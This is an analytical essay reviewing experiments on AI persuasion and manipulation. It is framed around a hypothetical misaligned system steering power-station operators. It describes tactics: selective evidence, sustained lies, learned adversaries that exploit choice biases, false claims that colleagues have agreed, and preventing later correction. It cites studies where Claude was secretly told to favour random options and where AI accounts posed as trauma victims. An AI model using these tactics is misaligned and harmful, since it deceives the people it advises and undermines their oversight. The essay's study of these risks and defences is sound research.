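The model also assumes that everyone knows what the possibilities are. The economist Tadepalli, who applied it to persuasive AI, thinks listing every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. Without a complete list, an AI would have more trouble calculating the best way to persuade someone, but the listener would also be less likely to notice which considerations the AI had left out.

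Listeners can partly protect themselves by thinking about the speaker's motives. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) sets out to model this. If a prosecutor with every reason to present his best evidence offers only a blurred photograph, the judge may conclude that he has nothing better, and the photograph then counts against him. She can only reach that conclusion if she knows what he wants. The operators at the power station lacked this protection because they thought the system wanted the station to run well.

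### Lies

A lie can get around the limit completely if the listener believes it. If the prosecutor could forge test results and the judge suspected nothing, she would convict all 100 defendants. But if she knew that he would report a flag regardless of the result, she would learn nothing from his reports and would acquit everyone. Liars therefore depend on a reputation for honesty, either their own or someone else's.

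They also need to know what the listener can check. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Other users had no practical way to check these identities and good reason not to demand proof.

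Lies become harder to sustain the longer contact continues. A forged order from head office works only until someone calls head office to check. A system that lied to the operators every day for months would have to keep its lies consistent with each other and with anything the operators might find out.

### Learning people's biases

A manipulator could instead exploit known psychological biases, though some of the best-known techniques are weaker than their reputation suggests. One such technique is the nudge, a subtle change in how somebody presents a choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites an analysis of many nudge studies that found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

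An AI may not need established psychological tactics to manipulate people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI agents with a hidden aim of steering people towards a bad choice, one of which was also given a set of these tactics. In hypothetical scenarios about emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either agent, compared with 13 percent with a neutral assistant. In scenarios about purchases, the tactics seem to have made the agent easier to detect, as 29 percent of the people who met it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent for the agent that had only the hidden aim.

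Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried a different approach, in which a machine finds people's weaknesses for itself. They used the same method for three simple games:

1. They took records of hundreds of people playing the game in the ordinary way.
2. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict each player's next choice.
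3. They trained a second AI system, the adversary, by letting it play against the first network instead of people, who would have been far too slow. The adversary earned a reward when the network behaved as the researchers wanted.
4. They tested the adversary on new people.

In the first game, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary tried to make them prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could control only when the rewards came. The researchers trained the predicting network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70 percent of the time.

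In simulations, the adversary rewarded the player generously for choosing the target square until the player settled on it, then only occasionally. It used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing, and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward on that square just after they left it.

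The second game tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10 percent of 350 trials. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the individual player. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

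The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a partner that repaid at random. A second version, trained to equalize final earnings, reduced the gap between the players, so the method can also serve a benign purpose.

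These results support the premise that people respond in regular ways that an outsider can learn. The networks that predicted their responses had no more than ten internal units, far fewer than current AI systems have. But the experiments are much weaker evidence of undiscovered weaknesses, because repaying generously and then stopping is a well-known swindle. The adversary also controlled every reward the participants received, and they were playing for cents and had no reason to suspect it.

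### What later experiments added

The game with two squares comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to test whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than psychological insight could. In their simulations, the results depended heavily on having the right model. A reward schedule designed around an accurate model of the simulated player got it to choose the target 64 percent of the time. A simple schedule based on intuition achieved 55 percent, and one designed around the wrong model only 53 percent.

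More than 3,000 people took part in the competition, and its organisers concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that the mathematical approach worked best. The most effective schedule used a model called CATIE, according to Technion UK (2025). Yet Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their own entry, based on a hunch that people like patterns, beat all the others. Their entry had an advantage over schedules fixed in advance because it could respond to each player's choices.

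Their program first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, so players kept discovering a new pattern. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time and earned no more than they would have by choosing randomly.

The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues achieved almost exactly the same result under the same limit on rewards. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, but a machine that searched for weaknesses did no better than a program designed by three researchers. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because they chose several details of their program arbitrarily.

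*Learning to Lie* (2025) also tested learned adversaries, in a setting closer to the power station. An AI assistant advised human teams honestly for 10 rounds, then tried to damage their decisions for another 15, using either a hand-built psychological model of the team or a model learned from data. The assistant did clear damage with the learned model, but its effect with the psychological model could have been chance. Only 25 teams took part, but this is further evidence that a manipulator's success depends on how well it can predict its targets.

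Some people are also harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversaries of this kind in the two simpler games and classed 36 percent of people as resistant. These people had hardly any preference between the options at the start. People's behaviour before the manipulation began helped to predict how susceptible they would be, which is useful for both protecting vulnerable people and targeting them.

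### Private facts and emotional attachment

A manipulator can also use private facts about a person, which it may be able to infer from his messages and behaviour. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that identifies highly anxious people and sends them frightening messages. The paper doesn't treat personalisation as harmful in itself. A good doctor also uses what she knows about a patient to choose which reasons to give him, but the same kind of knowledge makes manipulation more effective.

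Inferences about individuals are often wrong, especially when the trait is uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 engineers resent head office, and a system can judge whether each engineer feels this way with 80 percent accuracy. It will correctly pick out 8 of the 10 and wrongly pick out 18 of the other 90. If it sends all 26 a message that plays on resentment of head office, more than two thirds of them will find the message odd, and some may mention it to a colleague. A system that can hold a conversation does better, because it can test its guess with a harmless remark first. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that this ability to adjust to each reply distinguishes chatbots from earlier forms of mass persuasion.

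Long conversations also allow attachment to grow. El-Sayed and colleagues list features of AI systems that can encourage it, including politeness, flattery, imitating the user's manner, agreeing with the user's opinions, and claiming to care about the user. A manipulator must know what the person is missing, such as company or admiration, to use these features well. Attachment can make people check what they are told less carefully. The elderly man who set off to meet the chatbot Big Sis Billie in New York had only its own messages as evidence that it was a real woman.

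Attachment takes time to build and doesn't guarantee obedience, since people refuse requests from friends and spouses every day. A person who is fond of a chatbot may also have relatives who aren't fond of it and who notice when he prepares to leave home.

### Changing what people expect of each other

The methods described so far change one person's view of the facts or of the speaker. A manipulator can also change what people think others will do. Linch gives the example of a planned coup in which each general comes to believe that all the others support it.

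Suppose that each of ten operators would go along with the new line if they expected at least five colleagues to agree, and would otherwise refuse. All ten will refuse if they expect refusal, and all ten will agree if they expect agreement. A system can move the group from refusal to agreement by privately telling each operator that most of the others have already agreed. This doesn't change anyone's opinion of the line, and the claim is true by the time the operators discuss it with each other.

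This weakens the protection the prosecutor example seemed to offer, because the operators' beliefs can change how many of them agree, whereas a judge's verdict can't change whether the defendant is guilty. To exploit this, the system must know roughly how much support each operator needs to see before agreeing, and keep the operators from talking to each other for long enough. One operator who openly refuses or asks for a show of hands may be enough to stop it.

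None of this requires an undiscovered weakness in anyone's mind. The operators are behaving reasonably, given what they have heard.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks most people overestimate how easily others are fooled. He writes in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think* that people are, if anything, "too hard rather than too easy to influence", a view he also argues for in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

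His main argument, which he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, comes from evolution. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. Some gazelles leap on the spot to show wild dogs how fit they are, and the dogs can rely on this signal because a sick gazelle can't perform it. But a foetus has no honest way to signal how much nourishment it needs. It and its mother both produce large amounts of hormones in a contest over how much it gets, and their efforts don't change the result.

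Mercier also argues that humans started out sceptical rather than gullible, and grew more open as they got better at judging what others told them. He assumes that our distant ancestors were like chimpanzees, which generally ignore a person who points to where something is. This ability to judge, which he calls open vigilance, lets people change their minds when they hear a good argument, as most do when somebody shows them the solution to a logic puzzle they got wrong.

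Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, objected that these abilities evolved in a world without advertising or marketing research, just as our appetites evolved in a world without Doritos. Mercier agreed that the modern world is different but thought the damage was modest. In his view, the more common mistake today is to reject true information, as with people who distrust vaccines, who have heard the correct account and didn't accept it.

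He also points out that people don't always act on what they believe. Someone who had seen their boss shredding incriminating documents would be frightened and keep quiet, yet people who say that an all-powerful CIA organised the attacks of 11 September tend to say so openly and without fear. A system that manipulates people to get a power line built needs them to act, which may be much harder than getting them to agree with a statement.

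A critical review of the book in *Traditions of Conflict* says that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work. It quotes him as saying that persuading people against their existing views takes carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. This explains why crude propaganda so often fails, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence. Such a system could have real expertise, offer arguments that no human could fault, and earn trust through months of excellent advice, which are the signs people look for when they exercise open vigilance.

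The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. It shows only that listening to other humans benefited people on average. An adviser that is honest 999 times and lies once, when it matters most, may leave its listener better off on average until the lie.

Mercier's account doesn't rule out undiscovered weaknesses either. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, his web page about the book, explains false confessions, wild rumours and quack medicine as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. Even if people aren't gullible in general, a manipulator needs only a few such bugs and a way to find them.

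Artificial neural networks show that such bugs can stay hidden in a system that works well. Dezfouli and colleagues start from the discovery that networks trained to recognise images can misclassify a picture after a change too small for the human eye to notice. The networks' good performance on ordinary pictures had not revealed this weakness.

A similar weakness would be much harder to find in people. Researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial network and run it millions of times, but nobody can do this with a brain. A manipulator could practise on a model of a person, as the adversary did, but the model would be reliable only in situations like those in its training data. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may lead the model into unfamiliar situations, where its predictions are poor, and could then find a flaw that no person has. In the game with two squares,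 the adversary got its own model to choose the target 76.4 percent of the time, but got real people to choose it only 70 percent of the time.

One suggestion is to correct the model with new data from the people it got wrong, then repeat the process. A superintelligence could do the same, but it would have to experiment on people, who would often see its early attempts fail. If people have weaknesses of this kind, finding them may depend less on intelligence than on how many people the system can experiment on before anyone notices.

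### Defences that don't require outthinking the manipulator

A person who can't find the flaw in a clever argument can still refuse to act on it. Mercier defends something similar. He thinks it makes sense for people to mostly ignore information that contradicts their views when they can't tell where it comes from and can't question whoever is offering it.

Suppose that an adviser tells the judge whether each defendant is guilty and she has no way to check. An honest adviser is always right, and a dishonest one always says "guilty". If she ignores the advice and acquits everyone, she is right about the 70 defendants in every 100 who are innocent. If she follows it, she is right in all 100 cases with an honest adviser and in only 30 with a dishonest one. Following the advice gives her more correct verdicts on average only if the chance that the adviser is honest exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent.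 If the adviser is almost certainly honest, ignoring the advice leads to nearly 30 more wrong verdicts in every 100. But if a wrongful conviction is far worse than a wrongful acquittal, she should ignore even an adviser she mostly trusts.

This makes refusal most attractive for decisions that would be disastrous if wrong and impossible to reverse. Refusal would be ruinous as a general policy, because most people can't check what their doctor tells them or how their bank calculates interest. An organisation that refused all advice it couldn't verify would also lose ground to competitors that accepted such advice.

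Refusal doesn't help against evidence that is true but selected, because every item will pass a check. The listener has to ask how the speaker found the evidence and what else he looked at, and treat a vague answer as a reason for suspicion. Deciding beforehand what evidence would be enough also helps. The tired engineer at the end of the night shift would be safer with a rule that he never approves anything until the next day, which he could follow without understanding the system's reasoning.

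Refusing to listen to arguments also doesn't help against manipulation that uses none. The people who chose between two squares heard no arguments, but they could have protected themselves by tossing a coin for every choice. A coin picks the target half the time, however clever the adversary is. They could then expect 25 of the 50 rewards, about what people earned when the pattern-making program steered them, so the defence wouldn't have reduced their rewards. But for most decisions in life, choosing at random would be worse than being manipulated a little.

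People can also look for signs of manipulation in their own behaviour. George and colleagues propose fitting a small model to records of someone's choices and raising an alarm if their preferences drift outside the normal range. This requires a record of how people behave when nobody is manipulating them, which may no longer exist once everyone uses the same assistant. A second AI system could also check the first one's advice, but it may have weaknesses too. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-choice game and the trust game to look for such weaknesses in language models.

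All these rules are easier to keep when an institution enforces them, because a manipulator can weaken a person's willpower as well as change their beliefs. They are hardest to keep with an adviser that has proved useful. The operators trusted the system's advice about the new line, which they couldn't check, because its forecasts had proved right.

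## What experiments show about AI's power to persuade

For years, anyone testing whether an AI could persuade people had to use a human in its place. In the AI-box games, Yudkowsky typed the AI's messages. He never published the transcripts, so nobody else can check what he said or judge whether it would have worked on a different gatekeeper. He later played three more games for thousands of dollars and, by his own account, won one and lost two.

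Language models made real tests of AI persuasion possible, and the early models were roughly as persuasive as people. Hölbling and colleagues (2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders, according to Linch. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The newest models are most persuasive in live conversation, and most of the seven studies were done too early to test them that way.

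### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three dealt with political opinions and followed the same steps:

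1. A participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, one of ten, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software matched the participant at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that only chatted about something neutral.
3. The two exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody told the participant whether the partner was human.
4. The participant rated the statement again.

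The measure was the percentage-point shift, meaning the change in average agreement, compared with people who had the neutral chat.

Hackenburg and colleagues found gifted amateurs by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the top tenth. They hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They let the debaters choose the statements they expected to argue best.

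The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000. The debaters and the tournament's top performers also earned a bonus of about £8 to £10 per conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. The AI systems were instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
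| Members of the public | 132 people | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 people | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 people | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 people | About 16 hours of paid research in all, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
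| AI | 6 models | Instructions only | About 14 points |

In the coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

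Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best human, a coached debater, reached only 9.9 points. Among participants who had initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups.

### Why the AI won

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants talk with an AI limited to roughly the length and speed of human debaters' replies. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while an unrestricted AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. AI had beaten the coached debaters by 4.1 points without these limits, but with them the estimated difference was 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points.

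The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between people and AI. Slowing the AI also lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something nearly twice as much as it lowered its rating for making them feel understood. AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more, rather than because it understood people better than debaters do. But the experiment can't separate the effect of making more factual claims from the effects of other things that take words, such as answering an objection fully.

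If the AI's advantage comes from volume, reading speed will limit it. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take a little over seven minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute, or about half of the conversation. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about four points. If each further tripling added the same, doubling the AI's effect to 28 points would take over 1,400 claims in one conversation, or about 100 a minute, which is faster than anyone could read. To have that effect, a superintelligence would have to choose better things to say, and the experiment doesn't show how much better they could be.

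Two other large studies also suggest that facts are what make AI persuasive. AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues in work published in *Science* in 2025. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an average shift of around 10 points and that conversation worked 41 to 52 percent better than a single message. Models that included more facts were more persuasive. Tailoring the message to a person's attitudes and demographics did little, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by using personal information about them. The information used was quite ordinary, though, such as age and politics, so the finding may not apply to an AI that knows something more revealing, such as that a person resents head office.

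In the other study, conducted during real election campaigns, Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences several times as much as typical political advertisements do, according to Tadepalli, and facts and evidence again accounted for most of the effect. The participants were thinking about a choice they would soon have to make, so their opinions were probably firmer than opinions on an obscure policy.

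### The facts don't have to be true

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Unlike the judge in the Bayesian persuasion example, participants had no rule forcing the other side to report honestly.

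*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was allowed to lie. The AI was told to argue either for the theory or against it, and it could persuade people in either direction. People who talked to the AI that promoted the theory found it more informative and came away trusting AI more.

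Accurate arguments had some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced very large changes of mind more often than arguments for one, and a later correction undid the effect of the misleading conversation. Simply instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. But all of these protections depend on someone outside the conversation who knows the truth and can control the AI or speak to the person afterwards. A misaligned AI that set out to mislead the operators of a power station would try to prevent anyone from correcting it afterwards.

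### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as mere politeness towards the researchers. But it had shrunk by about six sevenths, so a persuader who needed lasting agreement would have to keep coming back. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people get used to them. The fading may not matter if a plan depends on a single decision, such as a manager's approval of a power line, because the manager only has to be convinced on the day he signs.

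### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion is of little use to a manipulator unless somebody acts on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which AISI tested whether AI could persuade people to act, with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent about seven minutes talking to each participant about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

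The conversation raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proportion in the second experiment rose from about 21 percent to about 40 percent.

Opinions about the petitions hardly changed by comparison. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, but the two experiments tested only 15 and eight versions, so they could have missed a moderate connection. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and an AI that could mix all the techniques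 raised it by 23.7.

The explanation may be that the AI changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures mostly from people who already agreed and hadn't got round to acting. Mercier's observation that beliefs often don't lead to action is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a manipulator can sometimes get people to act without changing their beliefs. At the power station, the system might have more success finding the one engineer who already wants a new line and helping him write the proposal than trying to persuade the colleagues who don't.

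In their fourth experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, a bigger commitment than signing a petition. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity over seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

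The ratio is impressive, but the sums are tiny. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to decisions about real donations. Participants had also only just been given the pound, and the canvassers had to work by text, without their faces or voices. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1 and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

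### Weeks of contact

Most of these experiments tested a single conversation with a stranger. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. They varied the AI's warmth across five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

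In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Attachment to the warm versions grew, though. Their users felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI. They also felt less understood over time. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to the way people can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much.

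A month of short chats was enough to make people want to keep an AI that they enjoyed less than they did at first, which would be useful to a manipulator. But the attachment was mild. It was strongest when the AI was moderately warm, and too much warmth put people off. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was also far from the best available, and the experiment didn't use the attachment to influence anyone.

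People told the AI a lot about themselves. On average, they rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, higher than any other measure of attachment, and emotional conversations raised that rating further. Giving the AI a memory of past chats did not change how much people liked it.

Knowing what people are holding back would also help a manipulator. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which reviews two years of experiments with over 80,000 participants, covers work on how well AI models can infer hidden information. Lie detection, a related skill, has been hard to improve. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to make computers recognise lies in written or transcribed statements. The average accuracy was 74.4 percent,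 compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is better than people usually manage without special methods, but large language models did no better than much simpler statistical programs.

This could mean that words alone don't contain enough evidence of lying, in which case a superintelligence would face the same limit. It could also mean that the training data were bad. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and a program can't learn to recognise lies from mislabelled examples. The programs also mostly judged finished statements, whereas an AI in conversation can ask follow-up questions.

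### Advice from an assistant that does the work

People in a debate know that someone is trying to change their mind, but the manipulative assistants in Sabour and colleagues' trial with 233 people hid their intent. In the scenarios about purchases, roughly 60 percent of people moved towards the harmful option with these assistants, compared with 36 percent with the neutral one. The scenarios were imaginary and nobody lost any money, so people had less reason to be careful than in a shop. The trial also didn't include a human manipulator for comparison.

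An experiment by the AI company Anthropic comes closer to the manager's position. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes how 50 people trained in statistical analysis used the company's assistant, Claude, to advise the board of an imaginary farming co-operative. They had to make five decisions, including whether to expand or close an advisory service. For each decision, Anthropic had tossed a coin to pick an option and secretly told Claude to favour it.

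The analysts chose the option selected by the coin flip 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if Claude had no influence. If Claude never put anyone off an option they would otherwise have chosen, then 50 percent would have chosen the selected option anyway, and Claude won over 36 of the remaining 50 percent, or 72 percent of those who could be persuaded. Even analysts who had already settled on the other option changed their minds in 60 percent of cases.

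Afterwards, 77 percent of participants used Claude's reasoning to explain their decisions, sometimes word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned Claude as an influence. Six people worked out that the study was about AI's influence on people, and none guessed that the advice was random.

These figures aren't comparable with the 14 points in the debates, because they measure choices between two options rather than agreement on a scale. The decisions were also judgement calls on which a sensible person might go either way, and the analysts knew nothing about farming and had nothing at stake, so it was reasonable for them to take an assistant's advice. The result is worrying because the analysts were acting reasonably and Claude needed no unusual technique to influence them. When they gave it the work, they also gave it many of the small choices that decided the outcome.

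### Why the 2026 elections showed no sign of it

If AI is so persuasive, we should see it persuading people outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that there is no sign of this, and his main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads and admitted that the ads weren't very effective. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 percent replied, though 10 to 20 percent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

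Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI advertising. If it had changed minds, he reasons, they should have beaten their polls because of a late swing that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

This inference is weak. Polls miss only the persuasion that happens after the last poll. If an advertisement won over a voter in September, an October poll would have recorded the voter's new preference. Polls also go wrong for reasons unrelated to advertising, such as who answers the phone and who turns out to vote. If the Republicans had bought no AI advertisements, the error might have been five points. Measuring the advertisements' effect would require comparing similar places, or similar voters, that did and didn't receive them.

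The advertisements also differed from what the experiments tested, because a video made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections.

The texting campaign is a fairer test, but its reach was too small for any effect to show up in an election. Suppose a chatbot texts 100,000 voters and 1.7 percent reply. If each of those 1,700 people shifts by the full 14 points found in the laboratory, average opinion among the 100,000 moves by 0.24 points, which is too little for any poll to detect. So the chatbot could be as persuasive as the experiments suggest without having a detectable effect. The election does show that campaigns don't already have a tool that sways large numbers of voters whether or not they want to listen.

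Tadepalli's other evidence comes from covert propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the scale doesn't measure how the posts affected the people who read them. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and the most skilful are probably the hardest to catch. Still, a campaign that changed many minds would be difficult to hide completely.

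Simon thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. An AI can write messages for almost nothing, but getting people to listen costs as much as before. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would help campaigns, but it wouldn't transform politics.

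Linch also rates AI lower in the world than in the laboratory, somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional such as a salesperson or diplomat. This is compatible with the debaters' defeat because the rating covers a much wider set of abilities, including building relationships, shaping what whole groups believe and founding ideologies. Linch relies more on an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than on experiments. This may understate what AI can do, since an AI will have little effect if few people use it to persuade or it can't get anyone to listen.

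Linch also describes a case where AI did well outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum, and the accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98 percent of the forum's real users. In OpenAI's tests, written arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, had ranked only around the 78th percentile. The AI ranked higher on Reddit, perhaps because it was free to lie about who it was. The forum's members had come to have their opinions challenged, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

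The same is true of anyone who consults an assistant. The need to win attention protects people from persuasion by strangers, such as campaigns, advertisers and foreign governments, but it doesn't protect the manager from a system he asks for advice every morning. The midterms are therefore poor evidence about the situation the manipulation view describes, and the Anthropic experiment is better evidence, even though it had only 50 analysts.

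Labeling AI-written messages may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that telling people AI wrote a message doesn't make it less persuasive. An AI can also conceal what it is. In one AISI test that Faisal describes, Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI close to 90 percent of the time, but under 5 percent of the time after a single instruction never to say so.

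### A prediction from 2025

These results can help test a prediction by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that people are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks, because chance limits what anyone can achieve. It predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

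AI has caught up with people at forecasting but is not clearly ahead. The news agency AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about trained people and teams. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie.

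The prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. The professionals led by 20 points in spring 2025, but the gap was small by spring 2026 and barely changed by that summer. Two seasons are too few to show whether AI systems have reached a limit or only paused. If they pull ahead in the next year or two, the prediction will have been wrong. If they stay level with the professionals, that will be good evidence that both have reached the limit set by chance.

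AI beat world champions, but that doesn't show that the persuasion half of the prediction has failed. The prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest, which almost nobody has tested. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and someone who gives 21 pence to Save the Children is poorer but may well be glad to have given it. Sabour and colleagues had their assistants push people towards harmful choices, but the choices were imaginary and no trained human tried to do the same. Costello and colleagues showed that AI can lead people into false beliefs, but they didn't compare it with a human persuader either.

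A proper test would compare how well AI systems and skilled human swindlers can talk people into something that would really hurt them, but no ethics committee would allow it. Researchers could use small losses instead, for example by giving participants £20 and trying to talk them into a bad bet, but people may guard their savings much more carefully than £20. So this half of the prediction remains open, and the best evidence may come from fraud statistics.

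### What nobody has tested above the human range

The experiments compared AI only with people near the top of ordinary human ability. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than debaters and canvassers. Their persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor has an advantage over a stranger. None of these studies tested anyone at Linch's highest human level, that of a Bill Clinton or a Zhou Enlai, so AI's lead over the persuaders who were tested doesn't show that it has passed the best human persuaders.

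Experiments have also not tested several conditions that would suit a superintelligence. Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI works with the same people for months, does their work well, and then uses their trust for one important request. Of the closest studies, the one by Kirk and colleagues included a month of contact but no request, and Anthropic's included useful work and a hidden preference but only one task. Nor has anyone tested many copies of an AI that secretly coordinate what they tell the members of a group.

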